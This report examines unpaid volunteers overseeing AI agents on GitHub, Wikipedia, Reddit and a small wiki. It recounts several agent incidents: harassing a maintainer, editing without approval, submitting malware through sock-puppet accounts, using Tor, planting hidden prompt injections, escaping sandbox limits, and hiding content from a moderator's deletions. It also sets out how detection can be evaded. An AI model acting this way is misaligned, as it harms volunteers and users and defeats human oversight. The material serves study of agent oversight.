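# Unpaid human oversight of AI agents by volunteer communities

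## Who oversees AI agents without pay, and how the work reached them

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as posting a message or submitting code, with little or no human approval of each step. Many agents now act on sites that volunteers look after, including open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, Wikipedia, and discussion forums such as Reddit. Volunteers there have always checked what strangers contribute, to protect their project or community. Now that some of those contributions come from agents, this work is also a form of AI oversight.

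The volunteers did not build these agents or start them. The developer is the company or group that makes the AI model or agent software. The deployer, which many writers call the "operator", is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it a task. The platform is the service on which a community works, such as GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. A deployer can be one person at home who directs an agent to a software project, and the people who deal with the result may never learn that person's name.

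### How a stranger gets in

A software project keeps its files, and a record of every change to them, in a repository. Only a few people have write access, which lets them change the files directly. Anyone else copies the repository, edits the copy, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the edits to the original. A maintainer, someone who decides what goes into the project, reads the changed lines, may ask for corrections, and then either merges the edits into the project or closes the request.

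In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) distinguish five roles of the pull request. It groups changes for testing and merging, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records the reasons for them, shows who proposed and approved them, and lets people without write access propose them. The last role is the one that exposes maintainers to unknown agents, and it has proved hard to replace. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents on alternatives. Only two outlined another way for outsiders to contribute, and neither reported a project using it.

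A few communities were even more open. Jazzband, a collective that maintained Python software, let every member change its code directly. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced its closure in March 2026 in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Leidel wrote that the collective's rules suited a world in which the worst case was a member accidentally merging the wrong pull request, but that a flood of AI-generated spam had changed that.

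On Wikipedia, editors check changes after they are published. Anyone can edit most articles, and an edit appears as soon as its author saves it. Other editors watch the lists of recent changes, and any of them can revert an edit to restore the earlier version, because every article keeps its full history. Some experienced editors, called administrators, can also delete pages, lock them, and block accounts from editing.

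On most forums, moderators remove posts that break the community's rules after they go up, and may ban the accounts that posted them. Gilbert (2026), who studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about the past, describes this work in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Reddit's ranking rewards early answers, but good answers take time to write, so her team removes jokes, bare links and short replies to make room for them. The team also removes AI-generated answers because they arrive fast and take attention from the experts.

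When volunteers check contributions before they take effect, a backlog delays good contributions along with bad ones. If the checks come afterwards, bad contributions stay in public view until volunteers reach them.

Security reports also differ, because the outsider submits a claim instead of code or text. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, open-source projects typically invite anyone to probe their code for flaws, and maintainers then work with the person who reported a flaw to review the findings and develop a fix. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at a time. A report can take a maintainer two to eight unplanned hours, and maintainers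 can't safely skim it because a false report can look like a true one until somebody has tried to reproduce the flaw.

### Who does the checking, and who pays them

Each of these people has authority over only a small part of a platform. A maintainer can reject or undo a change, or ban a contributor from the project. A Reddit moderator can ban an account from one forum, and a Wikipedia administrator can block it from one language edition. Only the platform can close the account altogether, so an agent banned from one project can try another.

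Nearly all of Reddit's forum moderators and Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers, and Gilbert estimates that there are millions of volunteer moderators worldwide. Software maintenance is a mix of paid and unpaid work. In mid-2024 Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to look after code its business customers depend on, surveyed more than 400 maintainers and found that 60% were unpaid (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). The DevOps.com article *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that 24% of respondents did maintenance as an explicit part of a salaried job, 25% received something from donation programmes, 19% had income from Tidelift, and 5% got direct payments or donations from other companies. The unpaid 60% consisted of 44% of respondents who would have liked to be paid and 16% who wanted no money.

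These shares of paid maintainers add up to well over 40%, so some people must draw on several sources or count themselves as unpaid although they receive small donations. The sample probably leans towards paid maintainers, since nearly a fifth of respondents received money from the company running the survey. Axios writes that volunteers maintain the "vast majority" of open-source software. That could still be true of projects, since a small project is less likely than a famous one to have a salaried maintainer, but Tidelift counted people. Its figure also predates the large rise in agent activity, so it measures the share of maintainers who were unpaid when the agents came, not how the reviewing of agents' work is divided between paid and unpaid people.

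When a maintainer is paid for the work, their employer pays for the hours spent on a stranger's agent, though the employer usually has no more connection to that agent than a volunteer would.

### Why agents arrive there

GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia were open to newcomers before AI agents existed. Accounts are free, and none of these sites asks newcomers to prove that they know the subject. The effort of contributing used to keep numbers down. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf, the company's director of open-source programmes, recalls that in the era of mailing lists a contributor had to subscribe, learn a project's customs, format a change correctly and argue for it. This kept out some good people and did not guarantee quality, but most of those who got through had engaged with the project. Pull requests lowered the barrier, a change that was generally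 welcomed. Software can now write a pull request in seconds, and Wolf writes that "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

Deployers also have something to gain from contributing. A merged change appears on the contributor's public profile, and people build careers on contributions to well-known projects. Reporting a confirmed security flaw earns credit by name and sometimes a cash reward, called a bug bounty. The deployer receives these rewards even if an agent did the work, while the maintainer has to look after the code. Wolf adds that most contributors act in good faith, and that maintainers have long put up with large numbers of automated reports from scanning tools.

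Agent software then removed most of the remaining labour. Axios singles out OpenClaw, a freely available agent that lets almost anyone search open-source projects for possible bugs and send the reports without further involvement. Robinson has noticed that many people who submit reports can no longer answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. An agent may have done everything, or the person may have pasted in a chatbot's answer without understanding it. Volunteers often cannot tell which, and many of the available figures count both as "AI-generated". *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of the AI rules of 67 prominent open-source projects, describes AI entering through nearly every channel a project has: pull requests, security reports, code reviews and issues (public bug reports and requests).

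GitHub publishes the largest count of agent activity. In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests there, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which summarises the company's annual Octoverse report. That was more than 40% of all pull requests on the site, up from 17% in March. Sources still cite an older figure of 17 million a month but disagree on its date. Treude and Baltes date it to June, while the podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, dates it to March. The March date fits GitHub's statement that the volume grew about sixfold between March and September. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true total is higher, as Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Rojas also reports that 87% of agent-started requests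 change more than one file, compared with 79% of other requests, which tends to give reviewers more to read.

Most of September's 110 million agent pull requests probably never reached a volunteer. GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, which accounted for 81.5% of contributions in 2025, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. If agents' pull requests divided in the same proportion, about 20 million went to public repositories in September. This is a rough guess, because "contributions" covers more than pull requests and the proportion may have shifted since. Even 20 million would overstate the load on volunteers, because many people run agents on their own public projects. Willison, for example, writes that most changes to his projects now come as pull requests that the coding agents Claude Code or Codex open for him, which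 makes him both deployer and maintainer.

Two outside samples of public code give lower shares than GitHub's 40%. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million repositories of critical open-source software and found that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. The share that maintainers rejected fell over the same period, which is some evidence against dismissing everything agents submit. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found agent markers on 21% of sampled public pull requests up to the end of October 2026. The gap between these figures and GitHub's is consistent with agents working mostly in private, but different detection methods could also produce a gap.

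Estimates for forums and encyclopedias measure AI-written text, which is only a loose measure of agent activity. Gilbert cites figures of around 5% for Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40% for LinkedIn, and attributes part of the difference to volunteer moderators. Moderators may well account for part of it, but a professional network differs from an encyclopedia in many other ways that could also affect the figures.

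### Poor work, broken rules and harmful conduct

People who complain about AI in volunteer communities are often talking about three separate jobs.

Maintainers filter out contributions that are wrong, useless or too much trouble to fix. They call the worst of these slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated material that takes others more effort to check than it took to make. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool that a great deal of other software relies on. He told his users that slop had overwhelmed curl's bug bounty, and estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports submitted in 2025 were legitimate.

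Enforcing rules about bots means deciding whether an agent may take part at all, regardless of the quality of its work. Axios reports that Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, turned down an agent's contribution because the project was not accepting submissions from agents.

Catching misbehaviour means noticing that an agent is doing harm or trying to. According to the incident report that Willison quotes, an agent that the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing opened a malicious pull request on a real open-source project in July 2026, and a person publicly warned there that it contained malware.

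A volunteer may filter poor work, enforce bot rules and look for malicious code in one evening, on one queue, but each job requires a different judgement. To filter poor work, a maintainer has to judge the code and need not care who wrote it. To enforce a bot rule, the maintainer has to work out who or what is behind the account, however good the code is. To catch malicious code, the reviewer has to ask what it would do and why somebody wants it merged, because it may be well written and come from an account that breaks no rule about bots. Skill at one job therefore does not guarantee skill at the others. If a project has rejected a thousand bad pull requests, we can infer rather little from that about whether it would catch a well-made attack.

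### What a volunteer cannot see or stop

Developers and deployers also oversee agents, with much better information. A deployer knows the instructions it wrote and can usually read a log of the commands the agent ran, the files it opened, and often a version of its reasoning. Treude and Baltes describe a product from the company Entire that saves the prompts, transcript, and record of tool use alongside every piece of code an agent writes. They note that these records help people who already have write access but do nothing about outsiders. A maintainer looking at a stranger's pull request has only the changed lines, a description (which the agent probably wrote), and whatever history the account has. With only these, the maintainer can't easily tell whether the deployer asked for the change, the agent arrived at it alone, or no agent was involved.

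The deployer can also stop the agent, change its instructions or revoke its passwords. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off the customer and train later versions to behave differently. When a volunteer closes a pull request or bans an account, the agent behind it keeps running and may respond to the refusal, open another account or move to another project.

Volunteers do have some advantages. They know the project or the subject, so they can recognise a plausible change that would break something, and they know local rules that a developer's monitoring system may not cover. They owe nothing to the deployer. They also see how the agent affects other people, which a log of its commands may not show. A deployer's better view helps only if the deployer looks. Robinson's remark about reporters who cannot answer questions suggests that some deployers do not, in which case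 the maintainer who opens the report may be the first person to read it.

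## What happened when volunteers caught an agent

After someone spots an agent, they have to confirm what the account is, decide on a sanction, find the deployer, and notify the developer whose model the agent runs on. Four cases from 2026 left enough evidence to trace these steps. In February an agent publicly attacked a maintainer, and in March another lost its Wikipedia account for editing without approval. Later, a large group of agents turned an old wiki into a message board, and a few weeks after that, in July, an agent tried to slip malware into a software project. People outside the AI companies noticed something wrong in all four cases, but they were much less successful at the later steps.

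### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request on the charting library matplotlib. Willison (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the pull request responded to an issue about a minor speed improvement, which the project had tagged "Good first issue". Projects put that tag on easy tasks to attract newcomers. PC Gamer reports that this task was open only to human contributors.

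Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who handled the request, noticed that the submission looked AI-generated and that the account's profile displayed a row of crustacean emoji, which suggested a link to OpenClaw. He closed the request.

Up to this point, this was ordinary enforcement of a rule about bots. The agent then replied with a link to its blog, where it had published a roughly 1,100-word post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. It later posted an apology, but the original post stayed online.

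Shambaugh published what he could establish about the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his site, The Shamblog. The agent's pull request, attack and apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. The agent ran for six more days before its deployer came forward anonymously, without explaining why they had left it on.

The deployer described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the deployer's personal data. The deployer also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. If Shambaugh had wanted to report the agent, he would not have known which company to contact.

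The deployer supervised the agent very little. Its instructions were to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and set its own reminders for these tasks. It was also to keep a blog, so that the deployer could read about its work there instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the deployer usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the bad reaction at matplotlib, the deployer told it to act more professionally. The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

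The deployer also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech, but nothing that told the agent to harass anyone. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the deployer did not know when those two lines were added.

Shambaugh assigns odds to three explanations. He gives 75% to the agent having written and published the attack without the deployer's instruction, review or approval. He cites as evidence the 59-hour stretch, the speed at which long, researched posts appeared, and the invented facts in them. The deployer's own post, which has spelling mistakes and a wandering argument, also reads quite differently from the agent's. Shambaugh is unsure whether the deployer wrote the combative personality file or the agent gradually made it combative through its own edits, but he suspects a mixture.

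Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the deployer ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The deployer could send the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. The whole confession may also be invented, since outsiders have logs only of the agent's actions on GitHub. He gives the remaining 5% to a person pretending to be an agent. He knew of no earlier attack of this type, and cites a Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

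These estimates are Shambaugh's alone, and he was the target of the post. If they are right, there is a 95% chance that an agent wrote it, but still a 25% chance that a person wanted it written. He thinks it matters little to people in his position whether someone ordered the post, because either way harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace. It matters more to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because if the deployer ordered the attack, the remedy lies with the deployer. If the agent acted alone, the companies behind its models would also want to know.

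Shambaugh had found clues to the deployer's location and background but did not publish them, because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He asked the deployer to shut the agent down and GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. By the time he wrote, the account was inactive, but an outsider could not tell from that whether the agent had stopped or moved to another account.

### An unapproved bot on Wikipedia

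The agent TomWikiAssist broke a similar rule, but on Wikipedia, where edits appear at once. Wikipedia requires people to seek approval before they run an automated editing program, and nobody had done so for this one. Wikipedia's editors blocked the account for running unapproved bot scripts, according to Gizmodo. On 12 March the agent conceded on its own blog that it had edited at scale without approval and that the block was fair.

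In its post, the agent said it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it. It also insisted that its edits were accurate and cited their sources, and that no particular incident had led to the block. The agent's judgement of its own work is weak evidence that the edits were good, but the delay is believable. Editors who watch recent changes mostly look for damage, so they have little reason to investigate the account behind an edit that has a citation and no obvious error.

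To find out who was responsible, the editors asked the agent whether its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent objected on its blog that this was "not a policy question" but one about agency. The question mattered to the editors for a practical reason, because the owner could decide whether to open another account. But they had no way to check any answer the agent gave.

The blog post also shows that the block took away TomWikiAssist's account but did not stop the agent, which was still running and publishing on a site where Wikipedia's editors had no authority.

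### A student and a malicious pull request

In late July, a pull request arrived at myNetwork, a small open-source project on GitHub. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the code contained a dropper, a program that installs malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) gives his account, drawing on a Reuters report.

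The agent used accounts it had created under false names to dispute Demir's warning and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir did not realise that he was arguing with software, and when two accounts contradicted him, he began to doubt his conclusion. To check, he ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and used Anthropic's model Claude to help him assess it. He found that the code was malicious. While investigating, he discovered that the same agent had posted an issue on another of the developer's projects, with hidden text meant to manipulate the developer's AI coding tool. The maintainer confirmed that the pull request contained a dropper and closed it for security reasons.

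Demir caught the malware without recognising the agent. Testing the code took skill, a safe place to run it, and a willingness to continue when everyone else in the thread seemed to disagree.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deployed the agent, learned of the pull request through its own investigation, not from Demir. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. They ended every run of the evaluation within an hour of the alert.

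The volunteers and AISI caught the same agent separately. Demir had no way to alert AISI because nothing he could see connected the accounts to a government institute. AISI's own alert was partly luck, since it depended on the agent using Tor. The institute acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation live. If the agent had connected less conspicuously, Demir's public warning might have remained the only sign of trouble for some time.

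AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, which covered seven models, and found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) is a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

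After the alert, AISI informed Anthropic, OpenAI, the maintainer and Demir. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with, and it published its account on 4 August. This is the only one of the four cases in which the deployer identified itself, told the developers and explained what had gone wrong, all within about a week. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and partly credits human review for this. It also writes that in several instances harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

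### The wiki that agents used as a message board

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that dates from 2001 and was nearly dormant by 2026. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that it runs on a service operated by one man, Helmut Leitner, in Graz, Austria, although news reports called it a German website.

The agents that reached DseWiki in May were answering research questions under time limits, some as short as 13 seconds. Later groups received the same questions as earlier ones, so an agent could save later agents work if it had somewhere to leave its answers. OpenAI had set up the agents' internet access so that they could fetch web pages but, with a few exceptions, could not send data to them. However, DseWiki's old software accepts edits written into a web address, so fetching such an address could change a page.

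In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) summarises the timeline that outside researchers later reconstructed. The agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links to DseWiki on 24 May. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week, and dropped to zero on 22 June. The agents made a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. The episode lasted 52 days, which explains the "two months" in some headlines, but most of the edits fell within one week.

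Cornelißen explains that published totals vary because they measure different things. The researchers reported about 18,000 contributions across six wikis, while Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone. The researchers' public dataset contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki.

A moderator spotted the agents' posts on 2 June, nine days after they began on DseWiki, and started deleting them, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks, for a total of tens of hours. At the peak, the agents were creating about 400 pages a day and the moderator was removing about 100. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and each time someone restored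 it.

The agents adapted to the clean-up. On 19 June they noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and began making backup copies whose names started with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach them last. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the clean-up went on for another five weeks.

It is less clear what the moderator thought was happening. The accounts describe the moderator as dealing with spam, which people normally delete without reporting. There were signs of something else, since the writers of the messages identified themselves as agents and about half used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can type a name into an open wiki, and a moderator with hundreds of pages to delete had little reason to investigate signatures.

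According to Reuters, the group that followed up those signatures found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher. They had asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, which kinds of software would let a visitor write to a page just by fetching it. Its suggestions included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it named the family of software that DseWiki uses.

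Their report and the Reuters story appeared on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator first noticed the posts. The same day, Leitner put a notice on the front page saying that DseWiki had been the target of heavy AI agent activity in recent months, and that anyone who wanted to edit would now need a password from him. Requiring a password was the strongest sanction he had, and it kept agents out by ending 25 years of open editing for everybody.

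OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. In it, OpenAI called the agents "our agents" and said it had considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment (unintended behaviour by a model) that it had already published. The statement does not give the date OpenAI learned of the wiki or mention any contact with Leitner.

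OpenAI gave no date for its own discovery, so the moderator's, on 2 June, is the earliest on record. Willison presumes activity stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down, which would mean someone there had noticed by then. But the evaluation may simply have finished, and the July edits show that at least some agents could still reach the wiki.

Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before the story appeared and had kept quiet while they dealt with another incident. Fortune (2026) adds that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, which Willison calls a specific and quite narrow denial. He also finds a cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and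 need for more transparency*, OpenAI did not immediately reply when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

### How the Hugging Face breach differed

The other incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had again both developed and deployed the agents, which had again used a shared message board to coordinate. This time the target had its own security staff and tools.

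Hugging Face detected the breach and investigated it with help from its own AI. In a technical description of the attack quoted by Scientific American, the company traced many thousands of individual actions to an autonomous agent system running across a swarm of short-lived machines. The DseWiki moderator could not have established nearly as much from a list of edits. Even so, Hugging Face could not identify the model responsible, and OpenAI identified it after its own investigation.

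From then on the two incidents went very differently, and OpenAI contrasts them in its statement about the wiki. It says that at Hugging Face it "followed a traditional security incident response playbook", began working with the company immediately, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. According to Fortune (2026), it published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day, which OpenAI had requested and limited to the events of 7 to 13 July. For DseWiki, OpenAI issued a short public statement after a news agency had broken the story.

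Part of the reason Hugging Face got an answer and DseWiki's volunteers did not is that the company could produce evidence that was hard to ignore and had people whose job was to pursue it. But the incidents also differed in severity. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, whereas on DseWiki they wrote to pages that anyone could edit. OpenAI says it responded differently because the first incident had a security impact on itself and others, while the second looked like a research matter. A volunteer project might well have received the full response if agents had broken into its systems, and a company might have heard nothing if they had only filled its public wiki with junk.

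OpenAI's explanation still leaves volunteers in a weak position. Agents will often affect them through spam, unwanted edits or a rude blog post, which don't look like security incidents to a company deciding what to disclose. The moderator's tens of hours of work did not fit the procedure OpenAI used for Hugging Face.

### Where a community's powers end

Volunteers could act on their own sites, which was enough to deal with the immediate problem on three of the four. Matplotlib did not accept the code, Wikipedia blocked the account, and the malware never entered myNetwork. DseWiki's only comparable option was to close to the public, because agents could write there without requesting an account.

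A block works less well against an agent than against most people. Someone who loses an account loses a reputation that may have taken years to build, and has to decide whether starting again is worth the trouble. AISI's agents shared GitHub accounts with one another, and SC Media reports that when GitHub suspended one of the accounts, the agent filed an appeal. GitHub has more power than any volunteer, but its suspension removed only one of the accounts the agents were using.

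AISI could stop its agents within an hour of the alert. MJ Rathbun's deployer could have stopped the agent at any point in the six days after the attack, but Shambaugh could only ask for that. The DseWiki moderator had nobody to ask, and only the agents are known to have responded to the deletions at the time.

Tracing the deployer was harder still, and none of the four communities is known to have done it unaided. One deployer came forward anonymously, AISI identified itself, and outside researchers connected the wiki's agents to OpenAI, which then confirmed the link. The platform has information that maintainers can't see, such as the email address and network connection behind an account, but an agent can make that useless too by using Tor and disposable addresses. Hugging Face's experience suggests that even skilled staff with full access to their own systems may be able to establish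 only that some agent was responsible.

Shambaugh had clues about who was behind the agent but reasonably kept them to himself, since a wrong guess could have turned an angry crowd against an innocent person. Volunteers can pass such clues privately to a platform or the police, as a company's security team can, but they have less standing to insist on a reply.

Cleaning up after an agent can also make it harder to trace what happened. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, which protected other users. Shambaugh wanted the account preserved so that people could examine its activity. The DseWiki moderator, who was trying to get the wiki back, spent weeks deleting pages that would later interest researchers. Enough of the edits survived for the researchers to reconstruct the episode, but a moderator who permanently erases an agent's posts may destroy the only evidence available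 to outsiders.

How long a community waited for an answer depended heavily on the deployer. Shambaugh heard from the deployer in his case within six days of the attack. AISI published its account a week after its own alert. For DseWiki, 95 days passed between the moderator's discovery and OpenAI's statement. Publicity probably accounts for some of the difference. Shambaugh's story spread widely on the forum Hacker News, while the moderator's work got little attention until researchers and Reuters took an interest. This explanation is tentative because there are so few cases, and all four reached the press. News coverage would not include cases in which a volunteer deleted something odd and never learned what it was.

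None of the four communities could oblige a developer to reply. OpenAI acknowledged in its statement that the industry has no clear standard even for reporting such behaviour voluntarily, and promised to publish a framework within weeks. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had traced agents, apparently OpenAI's, to 12 further websites. The next day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described the people searching as volunteers.

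On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. The consultant Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten* that the foundation discovered this itself and that the report did not come from OpenAI. The foundation runs its own servers and employs people to look after them. A maintainer on GitHub or a moderator on Reddit has no access to the platform's server records and would have to persuade the platform to check them.

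## How volunteers recognise an agent, and how often they are wrong

Volunteers have to judge a suspected agent by what it posts and how it behaves. Most of the signs they use show only that an AI model wrote the text, not whether an agent or a person posted it.

### What gives an agent away

The text itself often raises the first suspicion. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit forums that restricted AI-generated content (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2023). Twelve mentioned recurring words, phrases or structures as clues. One, from a forum about the video game *Elden Ring*, described posts that kept restating a point instead of justifying it. Four compared a post with the way their regulars write, and four relied on knowing the subject. A moderator of r/museum, an art forum, said they would be suspicious of a sixteenth-century French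 painter nobody had heard of.

Six of the moderators also checked the account's age and earlier posts, and noticed when someone's writing changed abruptly between a post and their replies beneath it.

The speed and range of an account's activity are better evidence of an agent, because a person using a chatbot still has to read, paste and sleep. Shambaugh cited MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of continuous activity as one piece of evidence that it had acted alone. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) reports that Transformers, a widely used library of AI software, has a bot that flags pull requests from new GitHub accounts and from accounts that have copied unusually many repositories within 24 hours. Such checks also flag prolific people, and a deployer can get past them by using an old account or slowing the agent down.

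Checking for invented references is a poor way to find AI text. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a test by Wiki Education, whose courses bring new editors to Wikipedia. The organisation used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to screen 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, and about half of the staff spent a month reviewing them. Only 7% had fake sources, but more than two-thirds cited real sources for claims that those sources did not contain. An editor who checks only that a source exists would pass nearly all of the flagged articles.

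Questions can expose a contributor who doesn't understand the work. A moderator of r/changemyview, a debating forum, told Lloyd and colleagues that the team always tries to talk to the user rather than simply trusting a detection tool. But many people never answer such questions, and an agent may answer them fluently. The agent at myNetwork argued well enough that Demir thought its accounts belonged to people.

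The most reliable sign of an agent is a label that the agent or its deployer has left in place. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) describes three kinds: an account registered to a bot, a standard line such as "Generated by Replit" in the note that accompanies a code change, and a tool's name added to the contributor's name. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found explicit traces of AI in 5% of the 6,618 pull requests classed as human in a research dataset. A missing label is weak evidence that a contributor is human, since a deployer can turn the label off with one line of configuration.

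### Who wrote it and what it does

Volunteers can treat style, pace and labels as evidence of AI authorship, but they need different evidence of misbehaviour, such as a source that doesn't support the text, an unexplained program file, or a suspicious dependency (outside code that a change would bring into the project).

Knowing that an AI agent made a contribution does not establish misbehaviour, and knowing that a person made it does not rule misbehaviour out, because agents can submit sound fixes and people planted malicious code long before agents existed. Authorship decides the question only where a rule depends on it, as when Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist for running without approval.

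In software, evidence of who wrote a pull request and evidence of whether its code is safe are in different parts of the request. Ghaleb trained a classifier to separate agents' pull requests from people's and scored it by F1, a measure that combines the share of agents' requests it catches with the share of its flags that are right, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.85 using only the title and description, and 0.65 using only the code. A maintainer who studies the description may correctly conclude that an agent wrote the request and still not know whether the code is safe.

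### What maintainers call slop

Raskin and colleagues counted the pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. Maintainers often rename a request they consider slop, or attach a label to it, so the researchers searched titles and labels for terms such as "slop", "ai spam" and "rejected ai". The search covered pull requests up to the end of July 2026 in 10,000 popular, mature and active GitHub repositories, and returned 1,959 requests. The first author reviewed them and removed 173 that matched for some other reason, leaving 1,786.

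Maintainers had marked requests in only 76 of the 10,000 repositories. Two repositories accounted for almost 42% of the marked requests: transformers had 454, and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 had fewer than five. The marked requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had opened just one, though one account had opened 52. Maintainers marked 13 of the requests opened in September 2025, 62 of those opened in January 2026, and between 327 and 342 of those opened in each month from May to July.

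Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of these requests. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. Contributors disclosed their use of AI at the start in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. In the remaining 84.5%, maintainers had to infer it.

Maintainers' reasons ranged from checkable evidence to intuition. They cited a breach of the project's AI rules in 141 requests, changes that made no sense to them in 122, pointless changes in 92, missing evidence of testing in 67, and a failed build in 42. In 117 cases they said only that the request looked AI-generated. They gave no reason for 439 requests, the largest group. The paper calls this a majority, but by its own count it is about a quarter. Only seven explanations cited an explicit AI signature, and three mentioned possible malicious code.

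The slop label therefore covers mostly poor work and broken rules, and very little harmful conduct. It may also include clumsy work by human beginners, as Raskin and colleagues acknowledge. They are somewhat reassured that only 4.1% of contributors protested, but this is weak evidence, because a newcomer whom a maintainer mistakes for a bot may leave without protesting.

A search for labels also undercounts, because it finds only the requests on which somebody wrote one of the chosen words. It misses bad requests that a maintainer closes without comment or marks "invalid". Some requests disappear, as seven did between the search and the researchers' closer reading. A maintainer who rejects malware as a security problem, as myNetwork's did, has no reason to call it slop. Raskin and colleagues could measure how many of their matches were wrong but not how many cases they had missed, so they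 treat their total as a lower bound. The steep rise may partly reflect the spread of the word "slop" among maintainers.

### How well people and detectors do

Most people can't tell recent AI text from human text by reading it. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly better than guessing. This count slightly understates people's ability, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, and some studies had very few. In one study, two people rated application statements and correctly identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written ones, but the result didn't count as better than chance because there were only two judges.

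A warning may help people recognise an AI. In a small experiment that Ramos includes, with 21 participants, people judged correctly 85% of the time when they knew they might be chatting with an AI, and 52% of the time when they did not.

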